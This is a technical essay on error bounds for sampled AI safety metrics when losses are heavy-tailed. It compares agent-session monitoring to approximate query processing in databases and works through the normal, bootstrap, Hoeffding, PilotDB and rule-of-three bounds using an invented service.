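# Error bounds for sampled AI safety metrics when losses are heavy-tailed

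## Safety metrics as sampled queries

A sampled safety metric is an estimate of how an AI system behaved across all its sessions, based on the small share that someone has examined. Examples are the fraction of sessions in which an agent broke a rule and the average loss per session. Since most sessions go unexamined, the estimate needs an error bound, which is a range that should contain the true value in a stated percentage of samples. Standard bounds work well when no single session matters much, but they become unreliable when a handful of sessions account for most of the harm, because a sample will often contain none of them.

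Database engineers have worked for decades on a similar problem called approximate query processing (AQP), which means answering a question about a large body of data from a sample or summary of it, with a stated error. No established literature appears to treat AI monitoring as AQP under that name. The comparison is an inference from how the two practices work, and it fails in one important respect.

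### Tables, samples and intervals

A retailer might keep a database table of 10 million orders, with one row per order and a column for price. An aggregate is a single number computed over many rows, such as a count, sum, average, percentile or maximum. The database can compute the exact average price by reading every row, or estimate it by averaging 10,000 rows drawn at random.

Suppose the sampled prices average $25, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a price from the average) of $40. The typical error of the sample average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here $40/100, or 40 cents. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that error to either side of the sample average, from $24.22 to $25.78.

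The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure, not the particular interval. *Approximate Query Processing* (Chaudhuri, Ding and Kandula, 2017) explains it as the probability, before sampling, that the interval will contain the true answer. Coverage is the share of samples in which the interval does contain the true value. An interval labeled 95% can have coverage far below that, and the shortfall isn't visible from the interval itself.

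The idea reached database systems largely through online aggregation, which Joseph Hellerstein and colleagues presented in 1997. The database reads rows in random order and displays a running estimate whose interval narrows as rows come in, and the user stops it when the answer is good enough. AQUA, a system of the late 1990s, drew its samples in advance and sampled small groups of rows more heavily, so that queries about those groups would still find some rows. BlinkDB (2013) used records of past queries to decide which samples to store. Databricks commercialized it, and SnappyData and Facebook's Presto were among the engines that soon added approximate features, according to *A Handbook for Building an Approximate Query Engine* (Mozafari and Niu). Adoption remained limited, and Chaudhuri and his coauthors still found approximate query processing "largely confined to academic research".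 Later work includes PilotDB, which offers error guarantees in advance on top of ordinary databases. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) surveys a family of systems for text and video, in which a neural network must process each record before the system can count anything.

### A day of sessions as a table

That last family is the one that resembles safety monitoring. The average loss per session today, written as a query in the syntax that Kang gives for error targets, looks like this:

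```
SELECT AVG(judge_loss(transcript))
FROM sessions
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE
ERROR PERCENT 10%
CONFIDENCE 95%;
```

Each row is a session. The function `judge_loss` stands for an expensive examination of the session by a strong model or a person, called the judge, whose verdict counts as the reference label. If the metric is a rate, the function becomes a yes-or-no condition on the row, which database researchers call an expensive predicate. Kang's systems also use a cheap, fallible model to score every row. In monitoring, the equivalent is a proxy score, which an operator can use to choose which sessions to send to the judge.

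A hypothetical service runs 10,000,000 agent sessions a day and can have 10,000 of them judged. Losses are measured in dollars or any other unit that can be added up. Ordinary sessions lose 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but one session in 100,000 is catastrophic and loses 1,000,000 units. On a typical day, 100 catastrophic sessions lose a total of 100 million units, and the other sessions lose about 10 million. The true mean loss is therefore about 11 units per session, and catastrophic sessions account for about 91% of it.

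The volume is high but plausible. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a GitHub Copilot trace with 13.5 million sessions in one week, about a fifth of the invented service's rate. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) analyzes 13.9 million sessions from Microsoft 365.

A uniform random sample of 10,000 sessions has a probability of 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 90%, of containing no catastrophic session, in which case the sample average is about 1. On roughly 9% of days, the sample contains exactly one, and the average jumps to about 101. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its results average out to the true 11 over many days, but no single day's estimate is near 11.

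*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that monitoring agentic systems by their averages creates "false confidence". The paper mainly discusses defects in how the parts of a system fit together. In the invented service, sampling alone creates the same false confidence on nine days out of ten.

### Error targets and reported errors

The last two lines of the query specify an error target before any session reaches the judge. Many AQP systems instead run the query first and then report the size of the error. Chaudhuri and his coauthors call the first kind of guarantee a priori and the second a posteriori.

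An a priori target is much harder to meet, because the width of an interval depends on how spread out the values are, which is unknown before sampling. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the interval can be arbitrarily wide for a sum over a column with a large standard deviation or range. Uniform sampling gives an a priori guarantee only for counts, because each row adds either 0 or 1, so the spread has a known upper limit.

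The invented service shows how much the spread matters. If it had only ordinary sessions, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, meeting the query's target of 10% error at 95% confidence would take about 385 judged sessions, since (1.96/0.1)² is about 384. The catastrophic sessions raise the variance (the square of the standard deviation) to about 0.00001 × 1,000,000², or 10 million, and the standard deviation to about 3,162. Even after a correction for sampling most of the population, meeting the same target then takes about 7.6 million judged sessions, which is three quarters of the day's traffic and 760 times the budget.

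Targets can also be absolute or relative. An absolute target limits the distance between the estimate and the true answer. Kang's example is estimating the fraction of positive reviews with an error of at most 0.02, or two percentage points. A relative target limits that distance as a share of the true answer, so if the true fraction is 1%, a relative error of 2% allows only 0.02 percentage points. For rare events, an absolute target can be uninformative. The catastrophic fraction in the invented service is 0.001%, so a monitor that always reports zero meets an absolute target of 0.02 every day with 100% confidence, but misses every relative target below 100%.

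### When there is no exact answer to fall back on

A retailer who dislikes an approximate answer can run the full query. Mozafari and Niu consider this option an important reason customers accepted AQP products, and Kang attributes many systems' loose guarantees to it. The full query may be too expensive when a model must first read each record. For a month of footage from 100 traffic cameras, Kang puts the cost at about 4 cents for a query over data already in structured form, $18 million for a commercial machine-learning service, and $630 million for human annotators. The prices are several years old, but the machine-learning service costs hundreds of millions of times as much as the structured query. At ten cents a judgment, the invented service would pay $1,000 a day for its sample and $1 million a day for the exact answer.

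A database team can check its 95% intervals by drawing many samples and counting how many of the resulting intervals contain the exact answer. A monitoring team rarely learns the exact answer, so it cannot measure coverage on its own traffic and must rely on a proof and its assumptions.

The range of the loss column is also unknown in advance. Some error bounds require the largest value in a column. A database can record the largest order price as orders arrive, but a session's loss is unknown until the judge scores that session. Estimating the maximum from a sample is often futile, as Mozafari and Niu warn.

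### Heavy tails

A quantity is heavy-tailed when its extreme values, though rare, contribute much of its mean or variance. Statisticians make this precise with moments. The k-th moment of a quantity X is the average of X^k. The first moment is the mean, and the variance is calculated from the first and second moments.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that X exceeds x is x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. The number α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Integrating x^k against the density αx^(−α−1) gives a k-th moment of α/(α − k) when k < α. Otherwise the integral diverges and the moment is infinite. The mean and variance are therefore both finite at a tail index of 3, only the mean is finite at 1.5, and neither is finite at 0.9.

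| Tail index α | Mean | Variance | Share of the total in the largest 1% of values | Effect of a sample 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.6% | typical error of the average shrinks 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 22% | typical error shrinks about 4.6-fold |
| 0.9 | infinite | infinite | undefined | the sample average itself grows about 1.7-fold |

When the mean is finite, the largest fraction p of values holds a share p^(1−1/α) of the total, which gives the fourth column. The last column shows how heavy tails affect sampling. At an index of 3, the usual square-root rule holds. At 1.5, the sample average still approaches the true mean, but slowly, and the sample standard deviation does not converge. At 0.9, there is no finite mean, and the sample average drifts upward as larger and larger values turn up.

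The losses from a real day of ten million sessions are all finite, so their mean and variance are finite too. The same is true of any distribution with a cap. The hypothetical service has a finite variance of 10 million, but that doesn't help a team that judges 10,000 sessions. Infinite moments are a property of the statistical model, and in practice they are a sign that the sample is too small to include the rows on which the answer depends.

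### Rare events are a different problem

An outcome can be rare without being heavy-tailed. Whether a session was catastrophic, for example, is a yes-or-no outcome that is very rarely yes. Coded as 1 or 0, it has a variance of at most 1/4, however severe the catastrophe. An operator who judges 10,000 sessions and finds no catastrophe can therefore put an upper bound on the rate of catastrophes without knowing anything about their severity.

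No such bound exists for the average loss. If each catastrophic session of the invented service lost a billion units instead of a million, the true mean would rise from 11 to about 10,001. But on nine days out of ten the judged sample would contain no catastrophic session in either case, so no calculation on that sample could distinguish the two services. To turn a bound on the rate into a bound on the loss, the operator needs a cap on severity, or some other assumption about it, from outside the data.

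Even a simple rate depends on whether each row is a response or a prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that drawing more responses per prompt from the model Gemma left the share of unsafe responses at 0.63% but raised the number of prompts known to produce at least one unsafe response from 84 to 290.

### Which monitored quantities are heavy-tailed

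The best evidence of heavy tails concerns resource use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers. The mean cost of a session was $9.70, the median was $0.61, the 90th percentile was $13.40 and the 99th was $178. The most expensive 1% of sessions therefore accounted for at least 18% of the spending. A Pareto curve through the 90th and 99th percentiles would have a tail index of about 0.9, but two points cannot establish a power law, and budgets limit how much a real session can cost.

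In the 948,400 sessions that Zheng and colleagues analyzed, the median session made two model requests, while the top 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all requests and the top 10% made 67.9%. By the share formula, both shares correspond to a tail index of about 1.2, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. Some of this spread is due to chance. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that runs of the same coding task differed up to 30-fold in tokens, although the most expensive of four runs typically used only about twice as many as the cheapest.

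The evidence on how many people an incident affects comes from data breaches and cyberattacks, where the tails are even heavier. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for identities lost per breach. An index below 1 means the running total grows faster than the number of events. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found an index that fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, in a distribution cut off at about 200 million records. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, counted the insured organizations hit by each of more than 150 multi-victim events. Their fitted density falls as x^(−1.74), which gives a tail index of 0.74.

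These fits are less conclusive than their decimal places suggest. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution, and *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found a lognormal and a truncated Pareto statistically indistinguishable for hacking breaches. All moments of a lognormal are finite, whereas an uncapped Pareto with an index of 0.35 has no finite mean. Many error bounds depend on whether such moments are finite, and the same records are compatible with either answer.

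There is less evidence on money lost per incident. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) attributes about 80% of the losses in its set of cryptocurrency exploits to fewer than 50 incidents and fits a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. The variance would be infinite whether that exponent is the tail index or, as in the cyber-insurance study, the exponent of the density. The concentration of losses is better supported than the power law, because the reported test of fit has a p-value below 0.001, and a small p-value in such a test ordinarily counts against the fitted curve.

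The probability that a given prompt makes a model misbehave cannot be heavy-tailed in this sense, because it lies between 0 and 1, but it can still vary greatly between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for individual queries and found that risk often concentrates in the few with the highest values, which a small evaluation may not include. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports power-law-like tails in the success rates of jailbreak prompts for most of the models it tested, but those tails run toward zero and consist of prompts that almost never work. They determine how fast an attacker gains from repeated attempts and are unrelated to the size of a loss.

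Severity scores are bounded, so their average is easy to bound too, but the scale may hide a heavy tail. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the errors of 21 language models from 0 to 4 and acknowledged that on such a grid "asymptotic heavy-tail claims are not available". Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate of 0.586, but the number of errors above a given severity fell at different rates, with slopes of 0.655 and 1.122 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. As an illustration, suppose that each point of severity stood for ten times the harm and that the scale had no maximum. Those slopes would then be the tail indices of the harm, and the mean loss would be infinite for DeepSeek-V3.2 but finite for Ministral-14B. The severity values in the MIT AI Incident Tracker have a related limitation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats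 them as ordinal ratings, which rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another.

There appears to be no published measurement of the loss per agent session, the quantity in the query. *RiskNet* (2026) finds a heavy tail in the number of press reports per AI incident, which measures attention rather than loss. The closest work is on insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed". *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its severity scale against cyber and software losses but does not estimate real claim rates for AI agents. The million-unit loss in the invented service is an assumption, and an operator who wants to bound an average loss today has to make a similar one.

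## How database systems compute error bars, and when they fail

Database systems compute error bars mainly with a normal approximation, the bootstrap, or large-deviation bounds such as Hoeffding's inequality. The normal approximation and the bootstrap use only the sampled values, so their intervals are narrow, but they are unreliable when the sample lacks the extreme values that largely determine the answer. A large-deviation bound holds at any sample size, but it requires knowing the smallest and largest values a row could take, and the interval is often too wide to use. Macke, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Approximate Aggregation with Distribution-Sensitive Interval Guarantees*, call the narrow intervals "tight but not correct" and the wide ones "correct but not tight".

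### The normal approximation

The interval for the retailer's average order price was a normal approximation. For n judged sessions with an average loss of x̄ and a sample standard deviation of s, the same 95% interval is

x̄ ± 1.96 · s/√n

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the center. To estimate a total, the system multiplies both the average and its error by the number of rows in the table.

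The central limit theorem justifies the formula. If the variance is finite, the distribution of the average over repeated samples approaches a normal curve as n grows. The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, but the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the approximation error for independent draws. The true probability that the average falls below any given point differs from the normal curve's value by at most about 0.47 · ρ/√n, where ρ is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation.

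If the invented service had only ordinary sessions, with exponentially distributed losses, ρ would be about 2.4 and the gap at 10,000 sessions would be at most about 0.01. The catastrophic sessions raise ρ to about 316 and the limit on the gap to about 1.5. That limit is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The actual coverage depends almost entirely on how many catastrophic sessions enter the sample. On the 90% of days without one, the standard deviation is about 1, so the system reports 1 ± 0.02, although the true mean is 11. On the 9% of days with exactly one, the standard deviation is about 10,000, so the interval is 101 ± 196, or −95 to 297. This interval contains 11, as do those from samples with two, three or four catastrophic sessions, but they are all too wide to be of much use. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true mean about 9.5%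 of the time.

A larger sample eventually fixes this, but only when it contains many catastrophic sessions:

| Sessions judged | Chance that the sample has no catastrophic session | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 93% |

Rules of thumb about sample size can therefore mislead. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the normal approximation usually gives error bars far too small for language-model benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They consider it appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but benchmark scores usually have a known maximum. For an unbounded loss, 10,000 observations can be far too few.

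Systems that run AI models over data still commonly use the normal approximation. Kang describes the baseline method as drawing a uniform sample, running an expensive model on each sampled record, and computing a standard confidence interval. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) samples in batches and computes an approximate half-width with the same factor of 1.96.

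Systems also often compute several figures from the same sample, and these can all be wrong together. *Confidence Bounds for Sampling-Based GROUP BY Estimates* (Xu, Jermaine and Dobra, 2008) gives the example of a retailer that estimates sales in three regions from a sampled product table. If the sample misses the most expensive product, which sold in all three regions, the estimates for Asia, Europe and the United States are all likely to be too low. When errors are strongly correlated, there can be a 10% chance that all ten of a user's 90% intervals are wrong, though the user may expect about nine to be right. In the invented service, on a day with no catastrophic session in the sample, a dashboard would show a total loss of about 10 million units, plus or minus 200,000, when the true total is 110 million. Any trend line or cost forecast based on that sample would also be too low.

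### The bootstrap

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the variance formula with simulation. The system draws n rows from the sample with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes the answer on this resample, then repeats both steps a hundred times or more. The spread of the resampled answers estimates how much the original answer would vary from sample to sample. One common interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled answers.

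The main advantage is that the same procedure works even for a query that contains custom code, for which nobody has derived a variance formula. But it has much the same weakness as the normal approximation. *Knowing When You're Wrong* (Agarwal, Milner and colleagues, 2014) explains that its accuracy depends on the sample size and on how sensitive the query is to rare values. The paper warns that the estimate can be poor even with a million rows, and that the theory gives no guidance on how many would be enough.

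A bootstrap resample can't include a session that the sample lacks. On the 90% of days without a sampled catastrophe, the bootstrap therefore gives about 1 ± 0.02, as the normal approximation does. When the sample contains one catastrophic session, about 37% of resamples omit it, 37% include it once, and the rest include it more than once. The percentile interval then runs from about 1 to about 301. It contains the true mean, but overall coverage is again close to 10%.

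The problem is more obvious in queries for a maximum. No resample can have a larger maximum than the sample, and about 63% of resamples have the same maximum. The bootstrap interval therefore contains no information about larger values elsewhere in the table.

### Large-deviation bounds

A large-deviation bound limits the chance of a large error without assuming that the average follows a normal curve. Hoeffding's inequality is the most common one in databases. If every value lies between a and b, the chance that the average of n independent draws misses the true mean by ε or more is at most

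2 · exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the half-width of a 95% interval:

ε = (b − a) · √(ln 40/(2n))

Hoeffding's bound holds for every sample size and every distribution within the range from a to b. It allows for the worst case, in which half of the rows equal a and half equal b. Most columns are much less spread out, so the interval is usually much wider than necessary. On 100 queries from the video-analytics company Conviva, Agarwal and colleagues found that a system relying on Hoeffding's inequality would need samples 10 to 100 times larger than the accuracy target required.

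For the invented service, suppose the operator knows that a session's loss lies between 0 and 1,000,000. With 10,000 judged sessions, ε is about 13,600. Since losses cannot be negative, a sample without a catastrophic session gives an interval from 0 to about 13,600. This interval contains the true mean of 11, but it is too wide to distinguish a normal day from one a thousand times worse. Robert Serfling's version of the inequality gives a smaller ε when the sample covers much of the table. Even with this version, reducing ε to 1.1, or 10% of the true mean, would require judging all but about 65 of the ten million sessions.

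The range must also come from outside the sample. If the largest judged loss were 10 and the operator set b to 10, the interval would shrink to 1 ± 0.14 and again miss the true mean.

Bernstein-type bounds are often much narrower because they also use the standard deviation. Without constants and logarithms, their half-width is

s/√n + (b − a)/n

The range is now divided by n instead of √n. In a sample of only ordinary sessions, the standard-deviation term is 0.01 and the range term is 100, so nearly all of the interval's width comes from the possibility of an unobserved catastrophe. At 95% confidence, the omitted factors multiply the range term by more than ten.

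### Range trimming

Macke and colleagues tried to make such intervals narrower while keeping their guarantee. They identified two flaws in the existing bounds. Hoeffding's interval has the same width whether or not the sampled values lie near the ends of the range, a flaw they call pessimistic mass allocation. Bernstein-type bounds avoid this flaw, but both kinds of bound have a second one, phantom outlier sensitivity, which means that the lower end of the interval depends on the largest possible value even when the sample contains nothing close to it. The lower end allows for the chance that too many large values made the sample average too high, which can't have happened if the sample has no large values.

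Range trimming removes the phantom outliers. To compute the lower end, the system sets aside the largest sampled value and uses it in place of b when it applies the bound to the other n − 1 values. This is valid because, once the largest sampled value is fixed, the others are a uniform random sample of the rows below it. So the bound holds for the average of those rows, which can't exceed the average of the whole table. For the upper end, the system sets aside the smallest sampled value and uses it in place of a.

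The upper end still depends on b. Macke and colleagues hypothesize that no method can avoid this, because a sample may always have too few of the largest values. The impossibility results in the section on averages and totals make this precise. Macke and colleagues' database reads a and b from a catalog of column minimums and maximums, which a monitoring team doesn't have.

Suppose again that the sample has no catastrophic session, its largest loss is 10, and the operator knows the true cap of 1,000,000. With the published constants of the Bernstein-type bound that Macke and colleagues use, the trimmed interval runs from about 0.9 to about 2,400. Without trimming, the lower end would be below zero. Trimming therefore gives a useful lower bound on the average loss, but it barely changes the upper bound, which is the one a safety team mainly needs.

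The method works well on less extreme data. Macke and colleagues tested it on 606 million rows of flight records, allowing a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and every query returned a correct answer or one within its error tolerance. Finding the airline with the highest average delay took 47 seconds with an exact query, 40 with Hoeffding's bound, and 0.3 with the trimmed Bernstein-type bound. Finding airports whose flights left early on average took 102 seconds with Hoeffding's bound, twice as long as the exact query, and 13 with the trimmed bound. Most of the improvement came from using the standard deviation, while trimming at best roughly doubled the speed.

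An outlier index also narrows the range. It stores extreme rows separately so that the system samples only from the rest, but someone must already know which rows are extreme.

### Error bars on real queries

Agarwal and colleagues tested these methods on 69,438 queries from a week of production work at Facebook and 18,321 from a month at Conviva, all from February 2013. For each query, they computed the exact answer and a "true" interval, centered on that answer and just wide enough to hold the chosen share of sample answers. They then drew 100 samples of a million rows each and computed an error bar from each sample. A method failed on a query if its error bar was more than 20% wider or narrower than the true interval in at least 5% of the samples.

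The bootstrap's error bars were too wide for 23.94% of the Facebook queries and too narrow for 12.2%. The normal approximation applied to only 56.78% of the queries, and it gave incorrect error estimates for 24.86% of all the queries, or about 44% of those it applied to. Agarwal and colleagues consider narrow error bars worse than wide ones, because wide bars waste computation but narrow ones lead people to act on wrong answers.

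Queries for a minimum or maximum were the hardest. The bootstrap failed on 86.17% of them, compared with 23.19% of queries that contained custom code. Minimum and maximum queries made up 36% of the Facebook workload, which implies that they caused most of the bootstrap's failures there. The bootstrap must then have done fairly well on averages, sums and counts. That is hard to reconcile with the normal approximation's poor result, because the two methods usually agree closely on such queries. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

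The invented service would fail this test on every sample. Its sample averages are about 1 on most days and about 101 on most of the rest, so an interval centered on 11 needs a half-width of about 90 to contain 95% of them. The normal approximation instead gives a half-width of either 0.02 or at least 196.

Other tests have found good coverage. *Adaptive Indexing for Approximate Query Processing in Exploratory Data Analysis* (2025) reports coverage of about 95% across its experiments, and on one synthetic dataset the exact answer fell outside the interval for only 2 of 100 queries. *Accelerating Approximate Analytical Join Queries over Unstructured Data with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), whose guarantees are asymptotic, found its intervals valid with as few as 1,000 calls to the expensive model. These results show that large-sample methods can work with modest budgets, but they don't carry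 over to a column whose average depends on one row in 100,000.

### A diagnostic that splits the sample

Because failures were hard to predict from the query alone, Agarwal and colleagues added an automatic check, which they adapted from earlier work by Ariel Kleiner and others. The check uses small pieces of the existing sample to compare the calculated error bars with the real spread of answers. Drawing many fresh samples from the full table for this comparison would be ideal, but it would take too much computation.

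The system divides the sample into 100 separate subsamples and runs the query on each one. It measures how far the 100 answers spread around the full sample's answer and compares this spread with the error bar the method calculates from each subsample. It does this at three increasing subsample sizes. The method passes if its errors are small or shrink as the subsamples grow, and if at least 95% of the error bars at the largest size are within 50% of the actual spread. Otherwise, the system can use a more conservative bound or run the exact query.

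Overall, Agarwal and colleagues report that the diagnostic wrongly approved fewer than 3.1% of queries and wrongly rejected fewer than 5.4%. They also call its extrapolation from small subsamples to the full sample "merely a heuristic, with no known guarantees of accuracy".

On the invented service, the diagnostic would usually give the wrong result. Suppose it splits the 10,000 judged sessions into 100 subsamples of 100. On the 90% of days when the sample contains no catastrophic session, every subsample averages about 1 and the calculated error bars match the actual spread. The diagnostic therefore approves the interval 1 ± 0.02, which does not contain the true mean. If the sample contains one catastrophic session, 99 of the subsamples still average about 1, but the full sample averages about 101. The actual spread is then about 100, while nearly all the calculated half-widths are about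 0.2, so the diagnostic rejects the method even though the full sample's interval happens to contain the true mean.

The diagnostic can detect that an answer depends heavily on a few sampled rows, but more subsamples or better thresholds would not give it any information about rows outside the sample.

### PilotDB and error targets set in advance

*PilotDB* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is designed to meet an error target set before the query runs, such as a relative error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. It first runs the query on a small pilot sample, by default 0.05% of the table, and uses the result to calculate how large the main sample must be.

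From the pilot, the system calculates L, a value that the true mean probably exceeds, and U, a value that the variance of the final estimate probably stays below. U depends on the size of the main sample. The system then looks for a sampling rate that satisfies

z · √U / L ≤ e

where e is the target relative error and z plays the same role as 1.96. Because L and U can each be wrong, the system raises the confidence level to compensate. For an overall confidence of 95%, the default settings allow each bound a 1.67% chance of failure and calculate z at 98.33%, which gives about 2.39. If no affordable sampling rate meets the target, PilotDB runs the exact query.

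The guarantee depends on two assumptions about extreme values. The estimate must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors become rare at least as fast as under some normal curve, and the pilot must be large enough for normal-theory formulas to give valid values of L and U. Zhu and colleagues treat 30 sampled units as large enough. They justify the sub-Gaussian assumption with Hoeffding's inequality, which shows that any bounded quantity satisfies it. However, that normal curve may be as wide as the full range of the data, while PilotDB calculates U from the pilot's standard deviation.

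The guarantee fails if the pilot misses the tail. In the invented service, a 0.05% pilot contains 5,000 sessions and has a 95% chance of including no catastrophic session. Its mean and standard deviation would then both be about 1. For a target of 10% error with 95% confidence, PilotDB's formulas would give a main sample size of only about 700 sessions. That sample would almost certainly contain only ordinary sessions too, so the system would report a mean of about 1 with a guaranteed error of at most 10%, when the actual error would be 91%. If the main sample did include a catastrophic session, the estimate would exceed 1,000.

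On the other 5% of days, the pilot includes a catastrophic session. The pilot's values are then so spread out that L usually falls below zero. When that happens, no sample can meet the target, so PilotDB runs the exact query, and the service would have to judge all ten million sessions, at 1,000 times its budget. The 95% guarantee would therefore hold on about 5% of days, and only because PilotDB ran the exact query instead of sampling.

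In PilotDB's own tests, Zhu and colleagues ran queries from five benchmarks 20 times each at several error targets, and the errors always stayed below the target. One benchmark had deliberately skewed columns, but their values followed an exponential distribution, whose moments are all finite. The tests excluded minimum and maximum queries, which PilotDB doesn't approximate.

Much of the paper deals with a different problem, which occurs when a system samples whole blocks of neighboring rows to save time. Rows in the same block are often similar, so a formula that treats them as independent understates the error. In one query that joined two block-sampled tables, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 8% of the time. PilotDB corrects for this. Monitoring could face a similar problem if an operator sampled users and judged all of their sessions.

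PilotDB is also designed to avoid missing groups of rows when a query computes a separate answer for each group. In the tests, it made the pilot large enough to keep the chance of missing any group of more than 200 rows below 5%. The 100 catastrophic sessions would be too small a group for this protection, even if a column had labeled them in advance. For a 95% chance of including at least one of them, the pilot would need nearly 300,000 judged sessions, about 30 times the daily budget.

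## Bounding the rate of a rare event

An operator can bound the share of catastrophic sessions without knowing how severe they were, because the judge marks each session only 1 (catastrophic) or 0 (not). The number of hits (sessions marked 1) in n random draws follows the binomial distribution, which depends only on n and the true rate p. For any given p, the operator can calculate the exact probability of any number of hits at any sample size, without a normal approximation.

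### No hits and the rule of three

If the true rate is p, the chance that n judged sessions contain no hit is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a sample with no hits would have a chance of exactly 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

In the invented service, no hits in 10,000 judged sessions gives an upper bound of about 0.03%, or 2,995 catastrophic sessions in a day of ten million. The bound is valid, but it is about 30 times the true number, which is 100. A better formula couldn't lower it much, because a day with 2,900 catastrophic sessions would still produce a sample with no hits about 5.5% of the time.

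The numerator depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that estimates how many records match a written criterion from a sample of at most 1,000, and that must give a 90% interval even when the sample contains no match. At 90% the numerator is 2.3, so the upper bound on the rate would be 0.23% after 1,000 judged records without a match. A two-sided 95% interval assigns half of its 5% error to the lower end, so its numerator is larger, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives its upper end as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The same paper notes that an ordinary bootstrap interval is [0, 0] when every sampled value is zero.

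The formula assumes that the operator could draw the same session twice. Real samples don't repeat sessions, which makes them slightly more informative, so the bound is higher than necessary. For 10,000 sessions out of ten million, accounting for this lowers the bound only from 2,995 catastrophic sessions to 2,994. The difference matters more when the sample is a large share of the total. If the judge examined half of the day's sessions and found no hits, the rule of three would give a bound of six catastrophic sessions, while the exact calculation gives four.

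To support a claim that the rate is below a tolerance ε, the rule also requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) sessions without a hit. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this number as a stopping rule. When the true rate was 1%, this stopping rule wrongly supported a claim of "below 0.5%" about 0.25% of the time. For a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the formula requires about 300,000 sessions without a hit, or 30 days of the invented service's judging budget.

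Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prefers it to spontaneous reports for assigning a frequency to a side effect that emerged only after a drug went on sale. However, the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that the trial didn't observe. Similarly, if the operator of a safety dashboard judged half as many samples, the upper bound on a day with no hits would double, even though the service had not changed.

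### When the sample contains hits

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of hits x. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer hits would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance. Software calculates both from the beta distribution. *RubricWorld* (2026) writes the upper bound U and the lower bound L as

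U = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; x + 1, n − x)

L = Beta⁻¹(α; x, n − x + 1)

Here Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and α is 0.025 at each end of a 95% interval. L is 0 when there are no hits. An edit to an AI grader's rubric passes the paper's test only if the lower bound on the share of target cases it repairs is high enough and the upper bound on the share of cases it breaks is low enough.

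For 10,000 judged sessions out of ten million, the intervals for the day's number of catastrophic sessions are:

| Hits in the sample | Simple estimate for the day | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3,690 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 to 5,570 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 242 to 7,220 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,800 to 18,400 |

Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage never falls below the stated level, and is often above it. In the invented service, the interval misses the true count of 100 only when the sample contains two or more hits, which happens on about 0.5% of days, so its coverage is about 99.5%. The normal-approximation interval for the average loss, computed from the same samples, covers the true value only 9.5% of the time.

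Sometimes an analyst needs a single estimate instead of an interval, and that estimate can't be zero if it will be used as a divisor or in a logarithm. Jeffreys smoothing avoids zero by adding half a hit and half a non-hit to the sample, so the estimated rate is (x + ½)/(n + 1). This is the mean of the Bayesian posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior. With no hits in 10,000 sessions, the estimate is about 500 catastrophic sessions a day. It is not an upper bound, and for very rare events it mostly reflects the added half hit. In the invented service, a sample contains 0.1 hits on average, so the smoothed estimate averages about 600 a day, six times the true number.

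### Sample sizes for a precise rate

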